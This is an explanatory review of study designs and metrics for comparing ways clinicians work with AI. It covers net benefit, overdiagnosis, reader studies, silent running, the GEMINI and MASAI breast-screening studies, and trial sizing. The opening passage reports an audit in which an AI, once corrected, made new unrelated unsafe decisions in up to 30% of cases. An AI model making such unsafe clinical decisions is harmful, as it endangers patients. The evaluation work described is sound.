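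The audit also tested what happened after someone corrected the AI. Feedback that explained the problem, the right action and the reason fixed the original error in 73.6% of 150 cases, compared with 24.8% for a bare instruction to reconsider. However, a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases after the detailed feedback and in 19.7% after the bare instruction. Checking only whether the first error had disappeared would have missed these new unsafe decisions.

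### When ratings are enough

Ratings are a sensible way to reject a tool early. Because each of Fryback and Thornbury's levels is necessary for the next, a system whose advice clinicians rate as dangerous doesn't need a trial with patients. Early users can also point out that an alert appears too late or that staff don't understand it. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of early test at two public health facilities in Kenya. The team followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the first clinical evaluations of AI tools that covers evidence on how people use a system as well as its accuracy.

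Some changes are too small to justify a trial. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that a blinded comparison of outputs, followed by a monitored launch, may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. If a change is broad, high-risk and hard to reverse, they recommend testing it prospectively in the setting where clinicians will use it.

A rating can also be the outcome itself. If a clinic uses AI drafts to help patients understand their test results, the right measure is patients' reports of what they understood, ideally with a few questions to check. If it buys a scribe to reduce burnout, it has to ask the clinicians about their burnout. A physician's opinion that a letter is clear doesn't replace the patient's, and neither opinion shows whether the patient took the right dose.

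### Net benefit

For decisions to act or not, researchers can get closer to utility without following every patient's health. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that weighs correct positive answers against false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and *n* the number of patients. The *threshold probability*, *p*, is the lowest probability of disease at which acting is worthwhile.

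*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains *p* with the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Her threshold *p* is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She therefore considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so net benefit subtracts a ninth of a true positive for each false positive. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 ill patients in every 100 with no false positives.

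The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

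Warren and colleagues did not report net benefit. The calculation here uses counts derived from their percentages for the 45,602 women in the AI arm, where software replaced the second reader. If the service had recalled every woman flagged by the first reader or the AI, it would have recalled about 473 women with cancer and 5,296 without. After arbitration, it recalled 356 and 1,436. Arbitration therefore prevented 3,977 recalls, of which 117 (2.9%) were for women with cancer. It raises net benefit only if *p* is above about 3%.

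The table gives net benefit as the equivalent number of true positives per 10,000 women screened.

| Threshold (*p*) | False recalls that cancel one true positive | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 92 | 75 |
| 2% | 49 | 80 | 72 |
| 3% | 32 | 68 | 68 |
| 5% | 19 | 43 | 61 |
| 10% | 9 | −25 | 43 |

At a threshold of 10%, recalling every flagged woman would be worse than recalling nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. At 1%, arbitration does more harm than good because it misses too many cancers.

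People could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold should be above or below 3%. Vickers and colleagues doubt that a threshold of 2% or 3% is reasonable for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but consider it plausible for the much safer biopsy of a suspicious mole. A breast recall often begins with more images, and only some women go on to a biopsy. A service that wants as few missed cancers as possible might choose 2%, while one with long waits for assessment clinics might choose 5%. The London data favour arbitration at 5% but not at 2%.

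The main weakness of this calculation is that it counts a recall as a true positive even if the cancer was found up to three years later. Tests at the time might have found nothing, especially if the AI had marked the wrong place. The original screen had found only about 24 of the 117 cancers that arbitration lost. Arbitration would raise net benefit at any threshold above 0.6% if tests would have confirmed none of the others, or above about 1.8% if they would have confirmed half. The 3% threshold therefore probably makes arbitration look worse than it was.

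The formula can also compare modes. With about 347 true positives and 1,571 false positives after arbitration, the human arm has a net benefit of 58 per 10,000 women at a threshold of 5%, against 61 for the AI arm. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the higher expected benefit even when the difference could be due to chance, just as someone in a hurry would take the bus that has been faster on average. That is fair when switching is easy, but a screening programme that replaces thousands of human readings would find it hard to switch back, so it has more reason to wait for better evidence.

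Net benefit applies directly to advice-taking and adjudication when the decision is yes or no. A visit note is not itself a yes-or-no decision, but a hospital could apply the formula to one that depends on the note, such as whether to refer a woman with unexplained weight loss for suspected cancer.

### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. The diagnosis is correct, so it counts as a true positive and raises sensitivity, but the patient gets treatment she didn't need. A mode that finds more small, slow-growing cancers could score better on every measure of accuracy and still leave women worse off.

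Of the 723 cancers in the London study, 135 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread beyond the tissue where they began. Some in situ cancers become dangerous and others never do, and doctors can't reliably tell which. The net benefit calculation counted each in situ cancer the same as an invasive one.

Vickers and colleagues deal with this in their prostate example by counting only high-grade cancer as disease, so a biopsy that finds a harmless low-grade tumour counts as a false positive. Suppose a new mode of breast screening finds 10 more cancers but causes 100 more false recalls, and the threshold is 5%. Its gain is 10 − 100/19, or 4.7 true positives. If 4 of the 10 cancers would never have caused harm, the gain falls to 6 − 104/19, or 0.5. If 5 would never have caused harm, the new mode is worse than the old one.

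Even this correction is too generous, because it counts an overdiagnosed woman as having had only a false alarm when she may have had surgery and radiotherapy. It also requires someone to decide which cancers are harmless, which is much harder to do for an individual woman than for a whole screening programme.

### Clinicians' time and delay

The calculation can also subtract clinicians' time, expressed as true positives. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect. Dividing 1 by that number gives the "test harm" for each patient tested. If a screening service decided that finding one cancer was worth up to 500 arbitrations, the 5,283 arbitrations in the AI arm would subtract about 11 true positives. The threshold above which arbitration is worthwhile would then rise from 2.9% to 3.2%. Time makes little difference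 here because a review takes a couple of minutes and a missed cancer is so serious.

Time matters more in a crowded clinic. AI Consult costs 4 cents per patient, according to WEMU, but Sofi reports that the median visit in the first Penda study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If these were also the average times and visits filled an eight-hour day, a clinician would see about 29 patients with the tool instead of 37. The longer visits may have been better, but a study that follows only the patients who were seen would not count any harm to the eight who were not.

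Net benefit also does not account for when a patient gets the right answer. A delay of a few hours might matter for a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung, while a few days' wait for arbitration is unlikely to matter in breast screening, where a programme may invite women only every three years. A hospital can include timing in the comparison by counting a true positive only if treatment starts within a set time. A slower mode then loses credit for answers that come too late, and an early draft or alert gains credit even if it is no more accurate. Chen and colleagues similarly counted an action as omitted if the AI had not recommended it within a defined window.

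### Unequal effects

An average can improve while some patients do worse. In the London study, the AI arm was slightly more sensitive than the human arm overall, but 5.7 percentage points less sensitive on images from Siemens machines. That difference is two cancers out of 35, so it could be chance. A plausible cause is that only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of those in the UK screening programme. If the difference is real, a woman's chance of an early diagnosis might depend on which machine her local service uses.

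Suppose a new mode loses the equivalent of 10 true positives per 10,000 women at services with Siemens machines and gains 5 per 10,000 at services with other machines. If 16% of women attend the services with Siemens machines, the average is still a gain of 2.6 per 10,000. To detect the loss, researchers have to calculate net benefit separately for each group. They also need to decide in advance whether a gain for most women can justify a loss for some, or whether the mode has to be at least as good for everyone.

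Small groups make this difficult. Warren and colleagues studied 45,602 women, but 25 of the 29 subgroups they examined had fewer than 300 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. They recommend adding cases from under-represented groups to future datasets. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, to Fryback and Thornbury's six, because results from one hospital may not hold at another. A service with mostly Siemens machines would need to test the AI on its own images before relying on the London average.

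## Study designs that can show which mode serves patients better

To find out whether patients do better under adjudication than under advice-taking, a hospital must compare the two modes on similar patients. The cheapest studies use stored cases and take weeks. The most informative studies randomly assign patients to a mode and follow their health, which can take years. Researchers usually start with the cheap designs, which can rule out a bad mode and help plan a trial.

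### Reader studies on stored cases

In a *reader study*, clinicians work through old cases for which the researchers already have a reference standard. Suppose 30 radiologists each read three sets of 30 chest X-rays, one set unaided, one with the AI's answer on screen and one in adjudication. The researchers rotate the sets among the radiologists so that each X-ray appears equally often in every mode and a set of unusually hard X-rays can't put just one mode at a disadvantage. If the researchers want each radiologist to read every X-ray in every mode, they have to leave several weeks between sessions so that the radiologists forget the cases.

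Reader studies can include many examples of a rare disease, and researchers can safely plant false advice or faulty drafts to measure how many errors clinicians catch. But the results don't affect any patient's treatment, so these studies measure only accuracy and time. Clinicians may also behave differently when mistakes have no consequences and half the cases are abnormal. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) caution in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* that studies with weak methods can overestimate a test's accuracy.

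Studies that compare AI with clinicians on stored cases also don't compare modes of sharing a decision. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that grades blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients' homes on a four-level scale, from "not an issue" to "emergency". Six clinicians graded the same 500 readings, with three clinicians grading each one. Judged against the other clinicians' votes, the agent detected 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians 60.0%. However, the agent could search each patient's full record, while the clinicians worked from a prepared summary. The agent and the clinicians also each graded alone, so the study can't show what would happen if a clinician saw the agent's grade or if someone reviewed their disagreements.

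### Silent running

In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the AI assesses new patients as they arrive, but nobody who treats them sees its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British service that first ran its chest X-ray software this way. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that silent running can test the AI's accuracy on incoming cases, speed, technical reliability and ability to read the local data.

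Such checks matter because many failures start outside the AI model. In the GEMINI study, an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and images from 4,992 women never reached the AI. A silent run can reveal such a fault before anyone depends on the software. It can also reveal drift in the operating point, as it did for Kelly and colleagues in London.

For adjudication, silent running shows the discrepancy rate, and so how many reviews the hospital would have to staff, but not whether clinicians would act on the AI's answers. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* classifies evaluations by whether researchers ask people to respond to the tool, since they can judge the combination only if they do. The London reviewers overruled most of the AI's flags for cancers that the original screen had missed, though such flags may make an AI look useful in a silent run.

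### GEMINI, a paired study with one live workflow

A *paired* study applies two or more modes to the same new patients. GEMINI did this with 10,889 women who attended breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland in 2023. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the usual human readers had not recalled. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, and found cancer in 11 of them, in addition to the 106 cancers found by routine reading.

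That extra review was the only workflow that affected women's care. The researchers could also simulate other workflows, because the AI had scored every mammogram and the screening service had stored each reader's answer. In "triage negatives", the AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader agree not to recall a woman. In "triage", the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first, whether the answer is to recall her or not. By combining these rules with the extra review and different operating points, the researchers compared 17 workflows, all specified before data collection.

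| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of the AI's flags (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage negatives (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Extra review plus triage negatives (partly simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Triage at the strictest operating point (simulated) | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The third row is the primary workflow, which the team had chosen in advance as its main test. Its 31% saving assumes one reviewer for each extra review. GEMINI used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%.

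Each woman is her own control, so differences between groups of women can't distort the result. Routine reading found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in an earlier study at the same site and 9.7 in GEMINI. The rate may have been higher in GEMINI because the pandemic had delayed screening or because readers were more careful when they knew about the study. The extra review raised GEMINI's rate from 9.7 to 10.7, a rise of 10.4%. Comparing 10.7 with the 8.0 in the earlier study would have wrongly attributed a rise of about a third to the AI.

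The review could only add recalls, so it could not have lowered the detection rate in the live workflow. The useful results are how many more cancers it found and what downsides came with them. It found only 11 more, and given chance variation, the underlying gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 20. Four of the 11 were in situ, so some could be overdiagnoses.

GEMINI can compare the sensitivities of two workflows even though the number of undetected cancers is unknown, because both workflows had the same cancers to find. The ratio of their sensitivities is 117 to 106. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* calls this a paired screen-positive design because only people with a positive result get the definitive test. Estimating each workflow's sensitivity requires three years of follow-up, so that interval cancers have time to appear. Even then, GEMINI, like ScreenTrustCAD,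 can't show which workflow leads to fewer interval cancers.

### What the simulation assumes about readers

GEMINI measured how reviewers responded to the AI in the live workflow. They dismissed 1,290 of the AI's 1,345 extra flags, more than half of them because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume that reviewers would accept every correct flag.

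To simulate triage negatives, the researchers deleted the second reader's answer when the first reader and the AI had both decided against a recall. This also assumes that the first reader would have given the same answer if she had known that no colleague would look at the case. In practice, she might recall more women to be safe, or read less carefully because she trusts the AI to catch her mistakes.

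The simulations also assumed that the second reader would behave the same with fewer cases. Under triage negatives, she would read far fewer cases, but they would still include all 106 cancers, and radiologists tend to flag more mammograms when cancer is common. She might also read better with less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* acknowledges that the simulations could not fully account for changes in readers' behaviour. The simulations are best used to choose two or three workflows for a live trial.

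### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

A randomised trial can measure how each mode affects patients' health. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form. Researchers randomly assign patients to one of two arms, each with its own test and a stated rule for acting on the result, and then compare outcomes. In a trial of clinicians and AI, the arms would differ in collaboration mode instead of test.

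The main difficulty is size. A common approximation for an outcome that either happens or doesn't is:

patients per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two arms. The number 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A trial would need about 158,000 women per arm to distinguish GEMINI's detection rates of 9.7 and 10.7 per 1,000.

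Small trials are often inconclusive. Hot and colleagues cite one with 126 patients who had trouble swallowing. Pneumonia developed in 18.4% of those assessed with one test and 12% of those assessed with another, but the difference could have been due to chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would have required 986 patients.

A trial may find no difference because the AI's answers were no better than the clinicians', because the clinicians ignored the AI, or because the treatment didn't work. Researchers can't tell which from the outcome alone, so they should record the AI's answer, the decision and the treatment for every patient.

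Randomising individual patients makes the arms most alike, but the same clinician may then treat patients in both, and she will bring what she has learned from the AI to patients in the unaided arm. Randomising clinicians, as the UCLA scribe trial did, avoids this, though colleagues may still discuss what they have learned. Randomising whole clinics separates the modes more completely and is often easier to organise.

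The disadvantage is that patients of the same clinician or clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of patients by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

In this formula, *m* is the number of patients in each group, and the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. With 50 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, a trial needs 1.49 times as many patients. With 1,000 patients per clinic and the same ICC, it needs nearly 11 times as many. If a trial has only a few clinics, chance can also leave its arms unbalanced, for example by putting the two best clinics in the same arm.

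### Stepped introduction

In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every clinic begins without the AI, and all adopt it in random order. Managers who have already decided to buy the software may prefer this to a trial that denies it to half the clinics. The Wisconsin scribe trial used a similar arrangement for individual clinicians.

The weakness is that patients treated with AI tend to come later than those treated without it. Suppose three groups of clinics adopt an AI that has no effect, one group at the start of each of the second, third and fourth quarters of a year. Meanwhile, an unrelated improvement in care lowers the complication rate from 8.0% in the first quarter to 7.7%, 7.3% and 7.0% in the next three. If each group treats the same number of patients every quarter, the average rate is 7.8% without the AI and 7.2% with it, so the AI appears to prevent complications.

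Researchers can correct for this by comparing clinics with and without the AI in the same quarter. The correction is less reliable if the improvement reached some clinics before others. A parallel trial, in which half the clinics have the AI throughout, avoids the problem and is usually better if the clinics will accept it.

### Randomising only the patients whom two modes would treat differently

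If two modes lead to the same decision, the patient gets the same treatment in either arm. A trial that randomises everyone therefore includes patients who can't help show which mode is better. Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol (2000), in *Randomised comparisons of medical tests*, called such trials "not always efficient". A trial can instead give every patient both tests and randomise only those whose results would lead to different treatment.

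Suppose two modes lead to different decisions for 10% of patients, and in those patients the better mode lowers the rate of a bad outcome from 20% to 14%. The formula gives about 610 patients per arm for a trial in those patients. Finding all 1,220 requires assessing about 12,200 patients with both modes.

If a trial randomised everyone, the 6-point benefit would apply to only a tenth of each arm, so the average benefit would be 0.6 points. Assuming the same 20% rate in all patients, the trial would have to distinguish 20% from 19.4%, which takes about 69,000 patients per arm. That is 138,000 in total, 11 times as many people as the other design has to assess.

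The saving depends on the tests and the outcome. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (Elzner, Pepić and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. It assumes that the tests would disagree in 8.4% of women and that the better choice would raise the live birth rate in those women from 48% to 58%. A trial would have to test 9,286 women to find the 390 per arm it needs whose tests disagree. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) found that giving everyone both tests was nearly four times more efficient in one published example, measured by the number of people recruited.

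*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises two objections. First, staff would know that a patient's results conflict, which could affect their treatment choices and make it harder to get consent. Second, patients with conflicting results may be unlike other patients, so the findings may not apply to everyone. The second objection matters less when the only question is what to do about disagreements.

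Hooper and colleagues recommend randomising patients before they have the tests, so that a conflicting result can't influence who joins the trial. Hot and colleagues describe a design that also conceals any conflict between the results. With random disclosure, as they call it, every patient has both tests, but staff see only one result, chosen at random.

Adjudication suits these designs because the clinician and the AI have already recorded separate answers. Software could randomly assign each patient either to joint review of any disagreement or to the clinician's answer alone. In the second group, nobody would know that the AI disagreed. Such a trial is ethical only while it is uncertain whether review helps.

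A discrepancy doesn't always change treatment. In GEMINI, the AI's extra flags covered 12.4% of women, but review changed the decision for only 0.5% of women. In the earlier example, if 10% of patients had discrepancies but review changed treatment for only half of them, the average benefit among patients with discrepancies would fall from 6 points to 3. The trial would then need about 2,600 patients per arm, drawn from about 52,500. Researchers could not fairly avoid this by reviewing the discrepancies first and randomising only the patients whose decision changed, because senior readers would already have said those patients needed tests.

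### Why advice-taking does not fit this design

Once a clinician has seen the AI's advice, she can't give the answer she would have given without it, so researchers can't identify the patients for whom her aided and unaided decisions would differ. Co-authoring has the same problem, since she can't write an unaided note after reading the AI's draft.

Asking a clinician to answer before she sees the AI's advice, and again afterward, records her answers with and without it. This works only for the mode in which the AI's advice comes second, and it raises the same doubts as the Everett trial about the clinician's effort and the effect of a second look at the case.

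If a second clinician provides the unaided answer, most of the apparent difference between the modes could be a difference between people, because two clinicians often disagree even when neither has help. In the remote-monitoring study, any two clinicians gave the same reading the same grade only 59.7% of the time, and Kim and colleagues found that clinicians repeated their own grade only 75.8% of the time. A trial that includes AI-first advice or drafts therefore usually has to randomise all patients, clinicians or clinics, which requires a larger sample.

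### Contamination, learning and updates

*Contamination* means that patients in one arm get some of the effect of the other. For example, clinicians in the unaided arm might use ChatGPT on their own phones. If this removes a fifth of the difference between the arms, the trial needs about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.8²). Researchers can ask clinicians which tools they used, but excluding those who used AI would undo the randomisation, because they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

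Clinicians also need time to learn a new mode. A trial that counts results from the first day of use may underestimate the mode's eventual benefit, but one that discards the first two months leaves out harms that patients would face while clinicians are learning. Having clinicians practice on stored cases before the trial partly addresses both problems. Researchers can also report early and late results separately, which could show whether clinicians improve or lose skill over time.

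The software may change during a trial. In a parallel trial, researchers can compare the arms before and after an update, because both periods include patients without AI. In a stepped introduction, if an update came in the last quarter, every clinic would already have the AI, so researchers could not separate the update's effect from that of other changes. The simplest precaution is a contract that fixes the version. If a safety problem forces an update, researchers should record its date and what changed.

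### Non-inferiority margins

Many trials of AI test for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new mode is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This is reasonable when the new mode has another advantage, such as saving time, but choosing the margin requires judging how much harm that advantage is worth.

GEMINI's noninferiority margin was 10% of the routine result. For cancer detection, that is 10 or 11 of the 106 cancers, about as many as the AI added. The margin didn't affect the primary workflow's result, because that workflow also passed a test of superiority. But a workflow that found 5% fewer cancers could have passed the noninferiority test in a large enough study. The London study's margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity was equivalent to 36 of its 723 cancers.

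Small losses can also accumulate. If a hospital replaces its mode three times, and each new mode finds 10% fewer cancers than the last, it ends up finding 27% fewer than at the start. To prevent this, trials can compare each new mode with the original, or use a smaller margin.

Poor conduct can make a harmful mode look acceptable in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in most trials it makes a real benefit harder to detect. If clinicians in the AI arm ignore the software, the two arms will have similar results and the AI may be judged non-inferior. A claim of non-inferiority is therefore convincing only if the trial reports how often clinicians used the AI and followed its advice.

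### Bias from re-examining only the disagreements

When the AI disagrees with the reference standard, researchers may ask experts to review the case again, because the reference standard can be wrong. If the experts review only these disagreements, the AI's measured accuracy can rise but not fall.

Suppose a panel's answers serve as the reference standard for 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is truly right in 800 and the panel in 900, and their errors are independent. They agree in 740 cases, including 20 that both get wrong. Of the 260 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 80 and the panel in 180.

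The AI's accuracy is 74% when measured against the panel. If flawless experts re-examine the 260 disagreements, they correct the 80 panel errors among them, and the AI's measured accuracy rises to 82%. This is above its true accuracy of 80% because the 20 errors it shares with the panel still count as correct. If the experts see the AI's reasoning and wrongly accept its answer in a third of the other 180 cases, its measured accuracy rises to 88%.

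The check by Kim and colleagues was even more selective. The agent had graded 105 readings as more severe than the clinicians' majority vote and 38 as less severe. Two physicians re-examined the 17 of those 105 that the agent had graded at least two levels higher. They could see the agent's full reasoning and the original grades. Working separately, one supported at least some escalation in 15 cases and the other in 16. After discussion, they supported it in all 17, though in six they chose a lower grade than the agent's.

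This is some evidence that the agent's most surprising warnings were defensible. But no physician re-examined the 38 readings that the agent graded as less severe than the vote did, which could include missed emergencies, or the 324 where it matched the vote. The main accuracy figures use the original votes, so the re-examination did not inflate them. All of the study's authors work for the company that developed the agent.

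A fairer check would include a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements in both directions, and would hide who gave which grade. In the invented example, experts who checked one in ten of the 740 agreements would expect to find about two shared errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 20 shared errors, which brings the AI's estimated accuracy back to 80%.

### A three-arm trial of referral grading

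A trial of how hospitals grade referrals could compare unaided practice, advice-taking and adjudication. Family doctors send letters to specialist clinics, where a clinician decides whether each patient needs to be seen the same day, within two weeks, within six weeks or at the next routine appointment. An invented trial could have these arms:

| Arm | What the clinician sees | Who sets the final grade |
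|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The letter and the patient's record | The clinician |
| Advice-taking | The same, with the AI's grade and reasons | The clinician |
| Adjudication | The letter and record only | The clinician, or a second clinician if there is a discrepancy |

The AI would grade every referral in all three arms, but its output would stay hidden in the unaided arm. Before the trial, the team would run it silently at each hospital, set its operating points and lock its version. Clinicians would practise on stored referrals before grading real ones.

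A referral would go to review if one grade was within two weeks and the other was later, or if the grades were at least two levels apart. The reviewer would read the letter and record a provisional grade before seeing the other two. If nobody could review the case that day, the more urgent grade would apply. Reviewers would work only in the adjudication arm, so that they did not pass on what they learned from the AI.

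The main outcome would be death or an emergency admission for the referred problem within 90 days. The team would remove the study arm and all grades from the records, and two assessors would then use those records to decide whether each admission counted. Follow-up would include every patient, even those whose grades had matched.

**Size.** Suppose a three-arm trial is designed to detect a difference between outcome rates of 8% and 6.5%. Testing each of the three pairs of arms at the 5% level would give too many chances of a false finding. Dividing 5% by three raises the 7.85 in the formula to 10.47, and the trial needs about 6,250 referrals per arm. If it randomises clinicians with 50 referrals each, and the ICC is 0.01, it needs about 9,300 per arm, or about 28,000 referrals and 560 clinicians in all.

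Randomising individual referrals would take fewer patients only if clinicians who switched between modes carried little over from one to the other (contamination). If contamination shrank the difference between modes by a fifth, a trial that randomised referrals would need about 9,800 per arm. Randomising clinicians is therefore the safer choice here, though recruiting 560 of them would take many hospitals.

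The assumed outcome rate could also be wrong. Halfway through the trial, a statistician could check the rate across all arms combined without learning which arm was doing better. If the rate were 10% instead of about 7%, detecting a 1.5-point difference would take roughly 8,400 referrals per arm before the adjustment for clinicians. Elzner and colleagues found in simulations of a related design that this kind of blinded check controlled the chance of a false finding.

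**Analysis.** The team would analyse every referral in the arm of the clinician who received it, even if she ignored the AI, and allow for the tendency of one clinician's patients to have similar outcomes. It would also report the share of referrals graded urgent, reading time and net benefit, because a mode that graded everyone as urgent might look safe in the trial while making other patients wait. If all three arms used the same appointments, extra urgent grades in one arm could delay patients in the others, so each arm would need its own share of appointments.

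A further analysis could compare the unaided and adjudication arms only on referrals with discrepancies. Clinicians in both arms answer without help and the AI grades every referral, so the software can identify the same kind of case in each arm. If a fifth of referrals had discrepancies and review caused the whole 1.5-point difference, the difference within that fifth would be 7.5 points, which is much easier to detect. The comparison would be fair only if clinicians graded just as carefully when they knew a colleague might review the case. A clear gap in discrepancy rates between the arms would suggest that they had not.

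### Reporting guidelines

Different guidelines apply at different stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts silent running first, then early clinical studies that follow DECIDE-AI, then a randomised trial. It recommends SPIRIT-AI for the trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI for its results. STARD-AI, which the GEMINI team followed, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

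CONSORT-AI (2020) supplements CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting randomised trials. It requires researchers to state which version of the AI they used, whether it changed during the trial, how its output contributed to decisions and what errors it made. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the general guideline, so researchers reporting a new trial should use it with the AI supplement.

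Many trials omit these details. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports from 73 trials, nearly all of language models. Only 23.0% of the reports fully described the model's version, 36.5% fully described performance errors, and none fully explained how poor-quality input was handled. The review counted an item as reported only if every part of it was present, so some of the other 77% may have named the model but not said whether it changed. The median trial had 100 participants, far too few to detect most differences in patients' health.

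CONSORT-AI was also written before language models were common in medicine, and its reporting items do not include the standing instructions given to a model or the settings that control its output. Either can change the advice clinicians receive, even if the model version stays the same. Ko and colleagues call for a supplement for trials of generative AI. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models, already covers prompts and updates, but it was not designed for randomised trials.

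## Trials that followed patients to an outcome

Most randomised trials of AI in medicine measure what clinicians do but not how patients' health changes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson) reviewed 31 trials in heart and circulatory disease. AI improved the main outcome in 22 of them, but that outcome was usually a step in care rather than a change in health. AI made no significant difference in the other nine. A few trials, in heart disease and elsewhere, have counted deaths, failed treatments or cancers that appeared after a clear screening result.

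### How MASAI divided the work

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported breast screening or standard double reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis. Gommers and colleagues reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years, in the *Lancet* in January 2026.

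In the AI arm of MASAI, software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. MASAI therefore tested a mixture of delegation, in which the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and advice-taking, in which the radiologists made their decisions with the AI's marks available.

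Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. If all of that came from dropping the second reader, about 88% of the women in the AI arm had their mammogram read by only one radiologist.

The table combines the rates in the *Lancet* abstract with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

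| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why MASAI does not show a 12% reduction

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, the source of the widely reported "12% reduction". The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If both ways of reading led to the same interval cancer rate, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in about 41% of such trials.

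MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading does not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more, which would be about 19 extra women with interval cancers in a group this size. This result is useful because AI-supported reading saves radiologists so much time.

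The trial also met its main goal only narrowly. The usual approximation for a ratio of two rates reproduces the published confidence interval. With 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.21, and the trial would have missed that goal.

An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the 12% difference in later diagnoses in MASAI as nonsignificant, but much of the coverage claimed more than the data support. Press text carried by ecancer stated that AI-supported mammography reduced later diagnoses by 12%. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases". If the true reduction were 12%, a trial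 would need about 580,000 women in each arm to detect it reliably, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

The same caution applies to the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI arm had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), large cancers (38 against 48) and cancers of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59), and Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even for the aggressive subtypes, where the gap is widest, the approximate confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08. All three comparisons favour AI, but they are not independent confirmations because the same cancer can count in all of them.

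### The extra cancers found at screening

The rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) has stronger statistical support than the fall in interval cancers, but it is harder to interpret. Random assignment should give both arms about the same number of cancers, but the AI arm had 420 and the control arm 355. This is because AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, while the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

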